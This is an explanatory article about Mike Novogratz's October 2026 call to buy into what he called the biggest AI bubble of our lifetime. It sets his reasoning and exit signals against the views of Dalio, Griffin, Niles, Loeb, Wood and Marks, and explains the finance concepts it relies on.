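# Mike Novogratz's October 2026 advice to buy into an AI bubble

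## What Novogratz said and the market in which it was said

Mike Novogratz is an American investor who runs Galaxy Digital, a company that deals in cryptocurrencies and operates data centres. In early October 2026 he told a conference in Greenwich, Connecticut, that artificial intelligence was the "biggest bubble of our lifetime" and that investors should buy in, though people who announce a bubble usually tell others to stay away. A bubble is a rise in prices well beyond what the assets' future earnings can justify. It lasts as long as buyers expect to sell to somebody else for more. Bloomberg, a news agency, reported the remark on 7 October, and outlets from Malaysia to Greece then retold it, some with wording of their own.

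### The statement

Novogratz spoke at the Greenwich Economic Forum, which ran from 5 to 7 October. According to WAIFC's *Greenwich Economic Forum 2026*, an event notice from an alliance of financial centres, a pass cost $3,000 and the audience was institutional investors, asset owners, economists and policymakers. Professional investors can buy shares and pay for protection against a fall on the same afternoon, which is harder for someone who reads the advice in a headline.

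Novogratz said that bubbles "end spectacularly, and this isn't spectacular enough". *«Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη, η μεγαλύτερη φούσκα της ζωής μας»* (2026), bankingnews.gr's Greek account of Bloomberg's report, gives a longer version in which he first says that bubbles do not end the way "we" are ending today, and that he knows how they do end. On this reasoning, extravagance marks the last stage of a bubble, and he had not yet seen that stage. He also thought AI shares were cheap relative to profits and a political slowdown was unlikely.

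Tiarsmith (2026), in *Billionaire CEO*, an article for the investment site 24/7 Wall St., follows Bloomberg in saying that Novogratz made the remark on a day when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, reached a record. That day was most likely Tuesday 6 October, when the index closed at 7,818.93, its highest close ever (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum*, 2026). On Wednesday, the date of Bloomberg's report, it fell 0.22% to 7,801.77 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close lower as Treasury yields touch multi-year highs*, 2026).

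Novogratz managed a hedge fund (a lightly regulated fund for wealthy and institutional investors) before he founded Galaxy, where he is chief executive. Forbes puts his fortune at $4.3 billion. Galaxy is listed on Nasdaq, and its data centre business gives him a stake in the boom he was describing. He had earlier said almost the same thing about cryptocurrencies while starting a $500 million fund to invest in them, according to Capital Markets in Africa's *Novogratz Says Crypto Will Be Biggest Bubble of Our Lifetime*.

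### What the headlines added

Several phrases used to describe Novogratz's statement are not his. "Melt-up", a trader's term for a fast, record-setting rally as investors rush in, comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s headline, and Tiarsmith says that Novogratz did not use it. "Pile in" comes from Bloomberg's headline. "Keep buying" is 24/7 Wall St.'s wording, and it changes the meaning slightly, since only someone who already owns the shares can keep buying them.

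The Greek headline goes further, grouping Novogratz with Ray Dalio, who founded the hedge fund firm Bridgewater, and Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare disasters. It presents all three as warning of "the great crash". Novogratz does expect a spectacular end, but he advised buying rather than selling, as the body of the bankingnews.gr article makes clear.

The outlets also use two slightly different phrases, that AI is a bubble and that AI is in one. The first could suggest that the technology itself has no value. Novogratz's advice makes sense only on the second reading, that prices are too high.

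### The market on 6 and 7 October

The S&P 500 closed at a record high on 6 October, as Randall (2026) reported in *S&P 500 closes above 7,800 for the first time*. The Nasdaq Composite, which is weighted heavily towards technology companies, set its second record in two days. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI systems run on, approached a market value (share price multiplied by number of shares) of $6 trillion. Shares in its rival AMD rose 2.8% after its chief executive, Lisa Su, said that demand for computing still exceeded supply.

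These were all shares of AI-linked companies, whose profits depend heavily on AI spending, and the rest of the market had not kept up. The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026) put the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an older index of 30 large companies, about 5% below its August peak. The S&P 500 can set records while the rest of the market lags because it weights companies by market value. A 3% gain by a $6 trillion company adds $180 billion to the index's total market value, as much as a $180 billion company adds by doubling.

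Randall called the rally narrow but relentless. Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, head of equities at the Swiss bank UBS, similarly told clients that the bank still believed in AI's growth, but that fewer and fewer shares were producing the gains, which was a reason to diversify. The gains were broader on 6 October itself, when ten of the index's 11 sectors rose, but seven fell the next day.

Nvidia's share price was supported by real revenue, which reached $96.2 billion in its most recent quarter, more than double that of a year earlier. The company forecast about $108 billion for the next quarter. Most of this revenue is other companies' *capital expenditure*, the money a company spends on long-lived assets, in this case mainly chips and data centres. If a cloud company buys $50 billion of Nvidia's chips and expects them to last five years, it pays the $50 billion now but deducts only about $10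 billion a year from its profits, while Nvidia can count the revenue straight away. A rush of spending therefore raises the seller's profits at once but reduces the buyer's gradually, so the sector's combined profits can make its shares look more reasonably priced than they are.

The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the few biggest cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Microsoft alone had capital expenditure of $116 billion in its last fiscal year, and Nvidia's management expected the top five to spend a combined $1.3 trillion in 2027, as Tiarsmith reports. Nvidia, which made this forecast, hopes to receive much of the money.

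Bond investors were less optimistic. A *bond yield* is the yearly return a bond pays at its current price. A bond that pays $50 a year yields 5% to someone who buys it for $1,000. If the price drops to $900, the next buyer earns about 5.6%, before counting the gain when the borrower repays the full $1,000. Yields therefore rise when bond prices fall, and they show what borrowing costs. On 7 October the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5.368%, its highest since 2002, before settling near 5.29%; the 30-year yield was near 5.67%.

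High yields hurt share prices in two ways. An investor who can earn more than 5% a year from the US government will want a better return from anything riskier, so will pay less for the same expected profits. Companies that borrow to build data centres also pay more interest. Shares had still climbed to a record on 6 October, although yields eased a little that day. Novogratz thought borrowing costs were slowing the rally, but not enough to stop it.

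### Prices, profits and bets

Investors usually judge whether a share is expensive by its *price-to-earnings ratio*, or P/E, which is the share's price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. A $100 share in a company that earns $4 a share has a P/E of 25. If analysts expect the profit to reach $5 a share over the next year, the "forward" P/E is 20. The share looks cheaper on the forward measure only because analysts expect profit to grow, so if profit falls short of the forecast, the share was more expensive than it looked.

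In a bubble, buyers stop relying on profits. Suppose that a company's likely future earnings justify a price of $50 a share. Somebody who knows this pays $100 anyway, because the price was $80 last month and might be $130 next month. The buyer makes money if someone else who thinks the same way pays more. Once such buyers run out, the price can fall close to $50. Novogratz is in effect saying that more of these buyers are still to come.

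An investor who thinks prices are too high can also bet that they will fall. *Short selling* means borrowing a share, selling it, and buying it back later to return to the lender. Someone who sells a borrowed share at $100 and buys it back at $60 makes $40, less fees. If the share rises to $250 before it falls, the loss at that point is $150. The potential loss is unlimited because there is no cap on how high the price can go.

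A *put option*, a contract that pays off if a price falls below a set level by a set date, caps that risk. For $5, say, an investor buys the right to sell a share at $90 at any time in the next six months. If the share drops to $60, the right is worth $30 and the profit is $25. If the share never falls below $90 in those six months, the investor loses only the $5. A crash in the seventh month comes too late to pay off. Knowing that a market is in a bubble is therefore not enough to decide what to do, because a short seller can go broke before the price falls and a put holder also has to be right about the date.

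### Why it is hard to identify a bubble before it bursts

The definition of a bubble refers to future earnings, which nobody can observe. A simple formula that finance textbooks use gives an idea of how much this matters. If a share's yearly payments to its owner grow at a steady rate for ever, then

justified price = next year's payment ÷ (required yearly return − yearly growth).

If a share will pay $4 next year and investors require a return of 9%, it is worth $80 if the payments grow by 4% a year (4 ÷ (0.09 − 0.04)) and about $133 if they grow by 6%. At a market price of $100, the share is overpriced in the first case and underpriced in the second, and no one can forecast a new industry's growth over decades to within two percentage points. Higher bond yields reduce share prices by raising the return investors require. If that return rises from 9% to 10%, the $80 share is worth about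 $67, even though the company hasn't changed.

Eugene Fama, of the University of Chicago, pointed out that showing a price is wrong requires a model of the right price, and that when the two disagree the model may be wrong. In his 2013 Nobel lecture he defined a bubble as an irrational rise in price that implies a predictable fall, and argued that research had found no reliable evidence that anyone can predict falls in the stock market. Robert Shiller, who shared the prize that year, had compared about a century of American share prices with the dividends that companies later paid, and found that prices swung far more than the dividends warranted. His result makes it hard to believe that prices always follow earnings, but it depends on later dividends, which an investor in October 2026 could not yet know.

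Professional investors also disagree, partly because they apply different tests. 澎湃新闻's *三位华尔街大佬激辩AI泡沫* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site known in English as The Paper, includes two of them. Ken Griffin, founder of the hedge fund firm Citadel, said on 20 October that the AI boom had "almost certainly" become a bubble. He compared it with the dot-com boom, in which investors overspent and many companies failed, but Amazon went on to dominate its market. Howard Marks of the investment firm Oaktree had said two days earlier that he did not think the market had reached a true bubble. Marks considers investors' obliviousness to risk essential to a bubble, and thinks it is missing when all of Wall Street is asking whether there is one.

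Novogratz is hard to classify under Marks's test. He says in public that he is looking at the biggest bubble of his lifetime and recommends buying, so he is not oblivious but is not showing much restraint. If enough people reason as he does, prices can run well ahead of earnings even when everybody is aware of it.

Griffin's comparison with Amazon raises the separate question of whether a bubble does harm. In *Economic Bubbles Can Be Constructive*, Bernstein, Kovvali and Zhang (2026) distinguish constructive bubbles from destructive ones and argue that some may help long-term growth. That may well be true, but investors who buy at the top can lose money even if the economy benefits.

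Even a steep fall in share prices may not settle whether AI was a bubble. AI-linked shares had dropped sharply by late November, and the economist Paul Krugman was among those who called AI a bubble. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, Krugman (2026) wrote that AI would probably follow historical patterns. But he was less sure than he had been about the American housing bubble some 20 years before, because AI is a radically new technology and might not follow them.

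### Three views of the boom

Some investors deny that there is a bubble. Mary Callahan Erdoes, who runs asset and wealth management at JPMorgan, said in CNBC's *AI Isn’t A Bubble But Rather An Opportunity, JPMorgan’s Erdoes Says* that AI offered opportunities people did not yet fully appreciate or understand. Others think the bubble is about to burst. In Bloomberg's *Dalio Sees AI Bubble Bursting as Wealth Is Converted Into Money* (2026), Dalio said only that it would burst eventually, but in Singapore, in the week of the Greenwich forum, he warned that the burst was getting close. Novogratz agrees with Dalio that there is a bubble, but thinks its end is far enough away for investors to make money by buying now.

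## The case for buying into a bubble

Novogratz accepts that AI-linked shares will eventually fall hard, so to justify buying them now he has to show that the fall is some way off and that investors can get out when it comes. In Greenwich he mainly addressed when the fall would come. He had said more in May 2026 about whether investors could get out.

### The argument step by step

The steps below follow Tiarsmith's paraphrase of Bloomberg's report, with the missing links filled in to make the argument as strong as possible.

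1. Bubbles end in visible excess. Prices rise until nearly everyone who might buy has bought, and by then the deals and promises are too extravagant to miss.
2. That excess has not arrived, so there are still buyers to come.
3. AI-linked shares look cheap on P/E. Profits have risen along with prices, so buyers are not yet paying for hope alone.
4. Long-term borrowing costs are rising, but this slows the rally without stopping it.
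5. Nobody will slow AI on purpose. Both main American parties see the race with China as existential, meaning a matter of national survival, so neither regulators nor the industry are likely to hold back.
6. Investors should therefore buy, and watch for signs that it is time to leave.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. The next three are replies to people who think high prices, high interest rates or politics will end the boom early. Each can be disputed, and a low P/E is reassuring only if the profits last.

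Some simple arithmetic shows why anyone would buy shares they think are overpriced. Suppose that AI-linked shares gain 10% in every quarter that the bubble survives and lose 40% in the quarter when it bursts. If *p* is the chance of a burst in any one quarter, the expected return for that quarter is

(1 − *p*) × 10% − *p* × 40%

This is positive as long as *p* is below 20%. To beat a government bond that pays 5% a year, *p* has to be below about 17.5%. An investor who gets out after losing 20% instead of 40% can accept a *p* of up to a third. When Novogratz says the bubble is not yet spectacular, he is in effect saying that *p* is still small. Leaving quickly, as he advises, is a way to reduce the loss.

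The 10% and 40% are invented, but bettors have put a number on the odds. In May, those on the prediction market Polymarket gave the AI bubble a 22% chance of bursting by the end of 2026, according to Webull's *Space X, OpenAI, Anthropic IPOs Could Mark The Bull Market Top*. The bet required an industry-wide crash, so a milder fall might not have counted. A 22% chance over that period is about 10% a quarter, low enough for buying to pay in this example. But at that rate, someone who stays invested for two years has a 57% chance of being caught when the bubble bursts, so the case for buying depends on having a good plan for selling.

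### Why this bubble should be the biggest

Novogratz also expects the AI bubble to be bigger than those in railways, the internet or crypto, because he considers AI a bigger story. In remarks collected on CEOInterviews.AI's profile page *Mike Novogratz*, he says that a machine that never stops learning offers "in some ways an infinite ROI" (return on investment). On this view, people will risk almost any price to own part of it.

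The textbook formula for a justified price shows how this could happen. If investors require a 9% return, the share that was worth $80 at 4% growth is worth $400 at 8% and $4,000 at 8.9%. At 9% or more, the formula gives no price, so someone who sees no limit to AI's growth has no obvious point at which to stop buying.

This explains why people might overpay, but it doesn't justify the prices. If the return were infinite, no price would be too high and there would be no bubble. Novogratz must think the belief is at least exaggerated, and that other investors will keep holding it for a while. In these remarks he says that AI "will be" the biggest bubble, which suits his argument better than the headline's claim that it already is.

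### The symbolic ending

Novogratz had been more specific in May about how the boom might end, saying on his podcast, *All Things Markets*, that great bubbles end with something symbolic. A video transcript, *A Big Rally Is Coming... Prepare for a FACE-RIPPING Rally Before 2027* (2026), contains his two examples: the merger of the internet provider AOL and the media group Time Warner at the end of the dot-com bubble, and the fireworks when Britain handed Hong Kong back to China in 1997, at the end of the Asian boom.

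Novogratz's candidates this time were the initial public offerings (IPOs), or first sales of shares to the public, of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic develop AI, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, plans to put data centres in space. Novogratz expected the three to be worth $4 trillion together and to need $125 billion to $150 billion of new money.

He gave two reasons why the IPOs might mark the top. One was that Musk's story about colonies on the Moon and Mars could draw in the last investors and leave nobody else to buy. The other was the supply of new shares. Webull explains that institutions would probably have to sell some of their current winners to pay for them.

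Even a $150 billion supply of shares would equal only 2.5% of Nvidia's market value in early October, and it would be less than 4% of the three companies being sold. Employees and early backers own most of the rest of those companies and usually have to wait some months before they can sell, so a good deal more supply could follow.

SpaceX raised $75 billion in June in the largest IPO in history, and its value then climbed to $2.5 trillion, according to The Star's *Summer bubbles, autumn blues* (2026). The IPO did not mark the market's peak, since the S&P 500 set a new record on 6 October, the week Novogratz said the boom wasn't spectacular enough.

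It is hard to know what ending would be spectacular enough for Novogratz. SpaceX, which promises data centres in space, has held the largest share sale ever, and that is very close to the ending he had described. Perhaps he was waiting for the other two companies to go public; Anthropic expected to file its paperwork publicly within weeks. But he has set no threshold, so an investor following his advice can say that any market short of a crash isn't spectacular enough. Novogratz had said in May that if SpaceX turned out to be the high, it would surprise nobody "with hindsight". But an investor who sold when AOL and Time Warner announced their merger, two months before the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, would have missed a further rise of about 25%.

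His view of interest rates also changed between May and October. In May he thought oil might fall to the $60s a barrel, which would let Kevin Warsh, chair of the Federal Reserve, cut rates by the end of the year. He said this could be the "last juice" the market needed for a final surge. By October oil was near $100, the Fed was closer to raising rates than cutting them, and Novogratz was telling investors they were in a "bear market in interest rates", by which he meant a lasting fall in bond prices. He still advised them to buy, even without the rate cuts. That may be reasonable if AI spending can support the market on its own, but the fourth step of his October argument is much weaker than what he had hoped for in May.

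### Staying in and getting out

Novogratz's rule for the meantime is to "keep dancing" while the music plays and be very quick to leave. Chuck Prince, who ran the American bank Citigroup, used the same metaphor in July 2007 to explain why the bank was still financing risky takeovers. He lost his job that November, and the government rescued Citigroup a year later.

Novogratz thinks people get rich by riding trends, and that the hard part is forcing themselves not to sell something that goes up every day. But they also have to sell at once when the trend turns. When prices have dropped 5% in a day, it isn't obvious whether to hold or sell.

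Novogratz recommends owning put options as insurance, with expiry dates distant enough to provide "staying power". He warned against short selling because Nvidia, then worth $5 trillion, could double to $10 trillion before it fell. A short seller would by then have lost the full original value of the shares and would probably have had to put up more cash, while someone who owned puts would have lost only what they paid for them.

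Puts also suit an investor who owns the shares, as Novogratz recommends. Suppose $7,000 buys the right to sell $100,000 of shares for $80,000 at any time in the next year. If the shares double, the owner makes $93,000. If they halve, the owner loses $27,000 instead of $50,000. If the price doesn't change, the owner loses the $7,000 and has to pay again for another year's cover. Novogratz admits that puts are expensive and says they won't bail the investor out. He says their main use is to give courage. When the puts start to gain, the owner has some evidence that the world has changed and finds it easier to sell the shares.

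Novogratz held up "King Leopold" as a model investor, describing him as a young man who had left Anthropic to start a hedge fund and held puts with a notional value of $4 billion to $5 billion. As Webull points out, he almost certainly meant Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI and whose fund, Situational Awareness, had disclosed about $8.46 billion of puts on chip companies. Notional value is the value of the shares that the puts cover, and the puts themselves cost much less. Such a filing also doesn't show whether the fund was betting on a fall or insuring other holdings, and it can appear several weeks after the end of the quarter. Other investors would therefore find it difficult to follow Aschenbrenner's example.

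### The exit signals

Tiarsmith says Novogratz watches for three signs: American shares and the dollar falling together, a jump in bond yields, and foreign investors selling US Treasury bonds. It is unclear where Novogratz said this. The signs are not among the points that Tiarsmith takes from Bloomberg, and Novogratz did not mention them when he explained in May how to get out. They do fit his complaints in October about the American government's $41 trillion of debt. It seems safest to treat them as Tiarsmith's account of his views rather than his own words.

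Shares and the dollar do not usually fall together in a crisis. Frightened investors tend to buy Treasury bonds, and foreigners need dollars to do so. Jeremy Stein, a Harvard economist, told EconoFact (2025) that over the past couple of decades Treasury prices had typically risen on days when shares fell, though less reliably when investors were worried about inflation. In 2008 foreigners bought large amounts of Treasuries and the dollar strengthened, even though the crisis had started in America.

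If the dollar drops along with shares, foreigners are probably selling and taking their money home. A European whose American shares lose 10% while the dollar loses 10% against the euro is down 19%, which is a good reason to sell more. *Simon White*, a MacroVoices interview with the market strategist, puts foreign holdings of American shares at more than $18 trillion. In *Is the dollar still a safe haven?*, former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers regards a simultaneous fall in shares, bonds and the dollar as a source of "apprehension".

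A jump in yields would mean that lenders were demanding higher returns because they feared either inflation or the government's borrowing. In August, the economist Steve Hanke thought this had already begun, telling Fortune (2026) that the "bond vigilantes", investors who sell government debt to punish policies they dislike, were active again. This signal is hard to use because the ten-year yield reached its highest level since 2002 on the day of Bloomberg's report, and Novogratz himself expected yields to keep rising but treated that as only a headwind. Unless he names a level or a speed of increase, investors can't tell when rising yields become a warning.

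If foreigners sold Treasuries, the government would have to find other buyers, who would probably want a higher yield. On $41 trillion of debt, one extra percentage point would eventually add about $410 billion a year to interest costs, as old bonds mature and the government replaces them. White argued that if foreigners were leaving American shares, there was no reason to think they wouldn't leave Treasuries too. However, the Treasury publishes its figures on foreign holdings about six weeks late, so they are not much use to an investor who plans to get out very quickly.

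The three signs also overlap. Foreigners who sell Treasuries and take the money home push yields up and the dollar down, so an investor might count one event three times. All three signs concern America's finances more than AI. If the bubble burst because AI companies' profits disappointed, investors might well rush to buy Treasuries, which would lower yields and support the dollar. The dollar rose in 2000 while the dot-com bubble was collapsing. It was also rising in late November 2026, although *Dollar Trading Flashes Red* (Brooks, 2026) attributes that to the Fed's tough stance, which was pushing up inflation-adjusted interest rates in America.

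### The comparison with 1997

The blurb for Tiarsmith's article says that Novogratz's reasoning involves "a 1997 comparison". This could mean two very different things.

On Wall Street, 1997 usually stands for the middle of the dot-com boom. In May, strategists were debating whether the AI market resembled 1997 or 1999, according to a headline on Fortune's *bubble* page. The difference matters to buyers because the market had nearly three years of gains ahead of it in 1997 but only a few months at the end of 1999. The 1997 comparison would suit Novogratz's claim that the bubble has further to run.

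But when he spoke in May about 1997, he meant the end of a boom in Asia. Britain handed over Hong Kong on 1 July. The next day Thailand stopped defending its currency, and a financial crisis spread across the region. The handover did not cause the crisis, so it was a symbol only in retrospect. Currencies and shares fell together, interest rates jumped and foreign lenders left, much as in the list of exit signals. The Asian reading therefore seems somewhat more likely, and it would make the comparison a warning about how the boom ends, not an estimate of how long it has left.

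### Dan Niles and a bubble with a date

Dan Niles, who founded Niles Investment Management and has followed technology shares since the dot-com era, uses 1997 in the Wall Street sense. In an interview published on 29 May (Guzman 2026, *Dan Niles*), he said, "We're in a bubble," but he thought it had at least a year to go.

Niles pointed out that the S&P 500 fell 11% at one stage in 1997 and 19% in 1998, as bad economic news alarmed investors. Companies kept building internet infrastructure throughout, and the index finished those years up 31% and 27%. He thinks AI is following the same course, so he sees scares about tariffs or oil as chances to buy, a point he also made in RiskReversal Pod's *Dan Niles* (2026). Those falls are a problem for Novogratz's plan, though, because an investor who was very quick to get out might have sold in both years and missed the recoveries.

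Niles bases his optimism on demand for computing. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks instead of answering one question, came into wider use in early 2026. He estimates that they use 10 to 100 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Agents also need more ordinary processors alongside specialised AI chips, so he expects older chipmakers such as Intel to benefit.

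Niles nevertheless expected some sectors, including chips, to be down 30% to 50% at some point in 2027, because a hundred companies can't each win half the market. He had begun to recommend holding more cash. A share has to rise 43% to recover from a 30% fall, and double to recover from a 50% fall. The main index of chip shares had already gained 82% that year when he spoke, so someone who had bought in January could withstand such a fall much better than someone who bought in May. His forecast is at least easier to check than Novogratz's, because it gives a date and a size.

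### Ken Griffin and the survivors

Citadel founder Ken Griffin called the boom a bubble in October, but the Chinese technology site TMTPost noted that he was not telling investors to get out. He thinks radical economic change usually comes with a bubble, and that the companies that survive it lead their markets for decades.

Griffin is less impressed than Niles by current demand. He said American companies had been "very uneven" in getting value from AI, according to TechSpot's *Citadel's Ken Griffin says investors are "almost certainly" in an AI bubble* (2026). Early in the year he called AI garbage, but in May he said he was depressed by how much it could do. By October he was predicting that entrepreneurs would have a golden era while established businesses lost the advantages that had protected them. If he is right, some of the eventual winners may not be publicly traded yet, so investors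 who buy today's AI-linked shares could miss them.

An investor who doesn't know which companies will survive can buy a little of each. If they put $100 into each of ten companies and nine fail, the tenth has to rise tenfold to return the original $1,000. Amazon eventually did far better than that, and Griffin said he wished he had kept his shares. But keeping them would have been hard, because Amazon lost more than 90% of its value between late 1999 and 2001 and didn't get back to its old peak until 2009. An investor following Novogratz's rule would have sold Amazon early in that fall, and the rule doesn't cover when to buy it back.

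## The opposing views: no bubble, or one about to burst

In 2026, some investors said AI-linked shares were worth their price, while others expected a crash any week. Novogratz's exit plan is unnecessary if the first group is right, and there is little time to use it if the second is. Both groups were looking at the same record profits, heavy spending and rising interest rates as Novogratz, and they disagreed mainly about which mattered most.

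### Profits, cash and low multiples

Dan Loeb, who runs Third Point, a hedge fund firm that manages about $24 billion, defended the big technology companies' spending on a podcast in May 2026. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta planned to invest a combined total of more than $700 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, mostly in AI. Loeb said anyone who expects no return on that has to believe the companies are "flushing money down the toilet", according to *Dan Loeb Says AI Isn’t a Bubble*.

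Loeb accepts that bubbles happen. He bet against shares before the dot-com crash and says he did well from it. He thinks AI is very different because the companies spending the most have strong earnings and can pay for much of the building from their own cash. A dot-com start-up that missed its targets had to close if investors refused it more money, whereas Alphabet could write off a whole data centre and still earn money from search advertising.

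Loeb also pointed to Anthropic's growth. Between February and late May 2026, its valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion, while its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $14 billion to $47 billion. Its valuation therefore fell from about 27 times annualised revenue to about 21 times. In a typical bubble, prices grow faster than the businesses behind them, but Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its valuation. Even so, 21 times revenue is a high price for a company that has to spend much of its revenue on computing.

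Third Point owned shares in Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, so Loeb had a financial interest in being right, though the firm had not staked everything on it. Its largest listed position, in Amazon, was worth $404 million, less than 2% of the money the firm manages.

Loeb's remark about the toilet leaves out what Dalio told Bloomberg in June about why great technologies produce bubbles. A company has to spend heavily on a new market or lose its share, and nobody can get the amount exactly right. Suppose AI will eventually earn four cloud companies $300 billion in total, and each spends $100 billion for fear of being shut out. Each has a sensible reason to spend, but together they spend $400 billion to earn $300 billion.

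Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, put more weight on share prices. He said in October that AI models were already good enough to drive real economic activity, which grew as people used them more. Shares in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta also traded at low multiples of earnings compared with their own history, which he found hard to reconcile with a bubble. The Canadian channel BNN Bloomberg summarised his view in a caption to Reuters' *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026). Luria said there was no bubble, "at least not yet".

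Some analysts accept Luria's point about multiples and still see a bubble. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels* that Peter Oppenheimer, chief global equity strategist at Goldman Sachs, wrote in August that technology did not seem to be in a valuation bubble but might be in an "earnings bubble". Peter Berezin of BCA Research had been arguing the same for months, and compared AI with boom-and-bust industries such as banking before 2008. A share can look cheap when its earnings are temporarily high. For example, a $100 share that earns $10 has a P/E of 10, but if half of that profit comes from a rush of orders that later stops, the P/E on lasting profits is 20.

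High profit margins don't rule out a bubble either. Conrad DeQuadros, head of economics at Citi Wealth, observed that earlier investment bubbles had squeezed companies' margins, whereas American margins were now close to record highs. Pringle (2026), in *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*, presents this as a real difference from the past. It may well be, but margins would also be high in an earnings bubble until orders slowed. Luria's evidence is therefore a good argument against the idea that buyers have stopped caring about profits, but a weaker one against the worry that the profits are temporary.

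### Cathie Wood on falling costs

Cathie Wood, founder of the investment firm ARK Invest, makes a bolder case, because she expects AI to speed up the whole economy. She set it out in May 2026 on a panel about financial crashes, transcribed in the Milken Institute's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*. She argued that the dot-com boom ended badly because the technologies weren't ready and cost far too much, and that they have since had 25 years to mature and are now cheap enough to use widely.

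Wood relies on Wright's law, an observation that the cost of making something falls by a steady percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. She puts the fall at 54% for AI hardware and software combined, so that

cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × 0.46ⁿ

After the industry's total output to date has doubled three times, each unit costs about a tenth of what it did at the start. Lower costs attract more customers, and their purchases bring the next doubling sooner.

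Customers gain from this, but companies that sell computing gain only if demand grows fast enough. If prices fall by 54% along with costs, customers have to buy about 2.2 times as much to keep revenue the same. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst on the same panel, thought demand was far ahead of supply for now. Telecoms companies in the 1990s laid fibre before anyone needed it, whereas today's AI models could probably fill twice as many data centres even if they never improved. But he also imagined a discovery that delivered the same results for 1% of the cost, which he said would be great for everybody "except investors in data centers".

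Wood expects American economic growth, after inflation, to reach 6% to 8% a year within about five years and stay there. In recent decades it has usually been between 2% and 3%. Growth that fast would justify much higher share prices if interest rates didn't rise too. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, warned Wood that they might. If people expect to be richer, they spend and invest before the extra output exists, the economy overheats, and the Fed may have to raise rates.

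In the textbook formula, two extra percentage points of growth raised the value of an $80 share to about $133. If the required return also rises by two points, from 9% to 11%, the share is worth $80 again, so Wood could be right about the economy but wrong about shares.

She was somewhat reassured that everyone now talks about a bubble, whereas in 1999, she said, there was "not a care in the world". She added that shares in companies applying AI to health care had done terribly, but in a real bubble anything connected with AI would go up. The panel's moderator, James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal, had already mentioned a counterexample, the sneaker maker Allbirds, whose shares rose sevenfold when it decided to move into AI.

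ARK owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Wood said ARK's published model put SpaceX's value in 2030 at $2.5 trillion, before counting any income from data centres in orbit. SpaceX's market value reached that figure in 2026, four years ahead of a forecast that many people already thought generous. Wood would reply that orbital data centres could multiply SpaceX's revenue 20 to 30 times. Evans said analysts in the dot-com years had called such companies "multi-stage rockets", because their value depended on the business after the next one.

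Her record is also mixed. ARK's main fund lost more than 70% of its value between early 2021 and late 2022, which she blames on failing to see how long supply shortages would last. That doesn't make her wrong about AI, but it shows how much investors can lose by paying too much, even when a technology forecast is broadly right.

### Howard Marks and the worried market

Howard Marks argued on 18 October that investors are too aware of the risk for this to be a true bubble, which is close to Wood's remark about nerves. He added that if enough people are carefully asking whether something is a bubble, the market will probably behave with restraint even if it is one, 澎湃新闻 reported. Marks was judging how investors behave more than what the shares are worth, so he shouldn't be counted among those who think AI shares are fairly priced.

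Owen Lamont, of Acadian Asset Management, uses almost the opposite test. Lichtenberg lists the four conditions Lamont looks for: extreme overvaluation, a surge of new shares for sale, a flood of new investors, and "bubble beliefs", meaning that investors admit prices are too high but expect them to keep rising. For Lamont, somebody who announces the biggest bubble of our lifetime and recommends buying is a symptom of a bubble, whereas Marks would take the same person as evidence that investors know the risk.

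Worry about a bubble makes a market safer only if investors act on it, for example by selling some shares. In July 2026 the market data firm Barchart posted that fund managers were holding the smallest share of cash in history. The post is thin evidence because it comes from a collection on a blog (IWB, 2026, *Early $GOOGL & $META investor Roger McNamee*), but it suggests that many of the worriers were fully invested.

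Warnings were common before earlier crashes too. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, asked about "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, more than three years before the Nasdaq peaked. By the time Marks spoke, chip shares were already falling hard, which tends to make people more aware of risk. His test probably identifies the wildest bubbles, but it seems less useful for ruling out one that most buyers enter knowingly, planning to sell before everyone else.

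### How Ray Dalio thinks bubbles burst

Ray Dalio gave his latest warning in Singapore on 7 October, the same day as Bloomberg's report on Novogratz. He called AI a "classic bubble" and said of its bursting, "I think we are close to that", according to IANS's *AI is a 'classic bubble' nearing burst* (2026). In September he predicted both an enormous gain in productivity and a bubble with "devastating effects on many people", and his reasons for the warning have little to do with whether AI works or makes money.

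Dalio's argument starts from a distinction between wealth and money, which he explained in a long essay in November 2025. Wallstreetcn's *Dalio interprets "When will the bubble burst"* (2025) contains most of the essay. Wealth is easy to create on paper. If a founder sells $50 million of shares in a start-up at a price that values the whole company at $1 billion, the company counts as $1 billion of wealth although only $50 million has changed hands. Similarly, on a stock exchange, the price of the last few shares sold sets the value of all the others.

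Credit then makes the paper wealth grow. People who borrow to buy shares don't have to sell other assets, so their purchases raise share prices without lowering other prices. Those shares, now worth more, serve as security for more loans. But borrowers have to repay the loans in cash, and the shares may not pay out enough to cover them.

The trouble begins when many owners need cash at once, perhaps because interest rates have risen or a tax bill has arrived. They can't pay interest or taxes with paper wealth, so they sell. Dalio gives the example of an investor who buys into an AI company for $100, borrows against the holding, and then sees the price fall to $25 as everyone sells together. If the loan was $50, the investor can sell everything and still owe $25.

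Falling prices force further sales by people who borrowed against their shares, even if they had no bills to pay. Suppose a lender allows loans of up to half the value of the shares, and an investor owns $100 of shares with a $50 loan. If the price drops 10%, the shares are worth $90 and the loan limit falls to $45. To meet it, the investor has to sell $10 of shares and repay $10, leaving $80 of shares and a $40 loan. The 10% drop has forced the investor to sell a ninth of the holding, and if thousands of investors are in the same position, their sales push prices down further.

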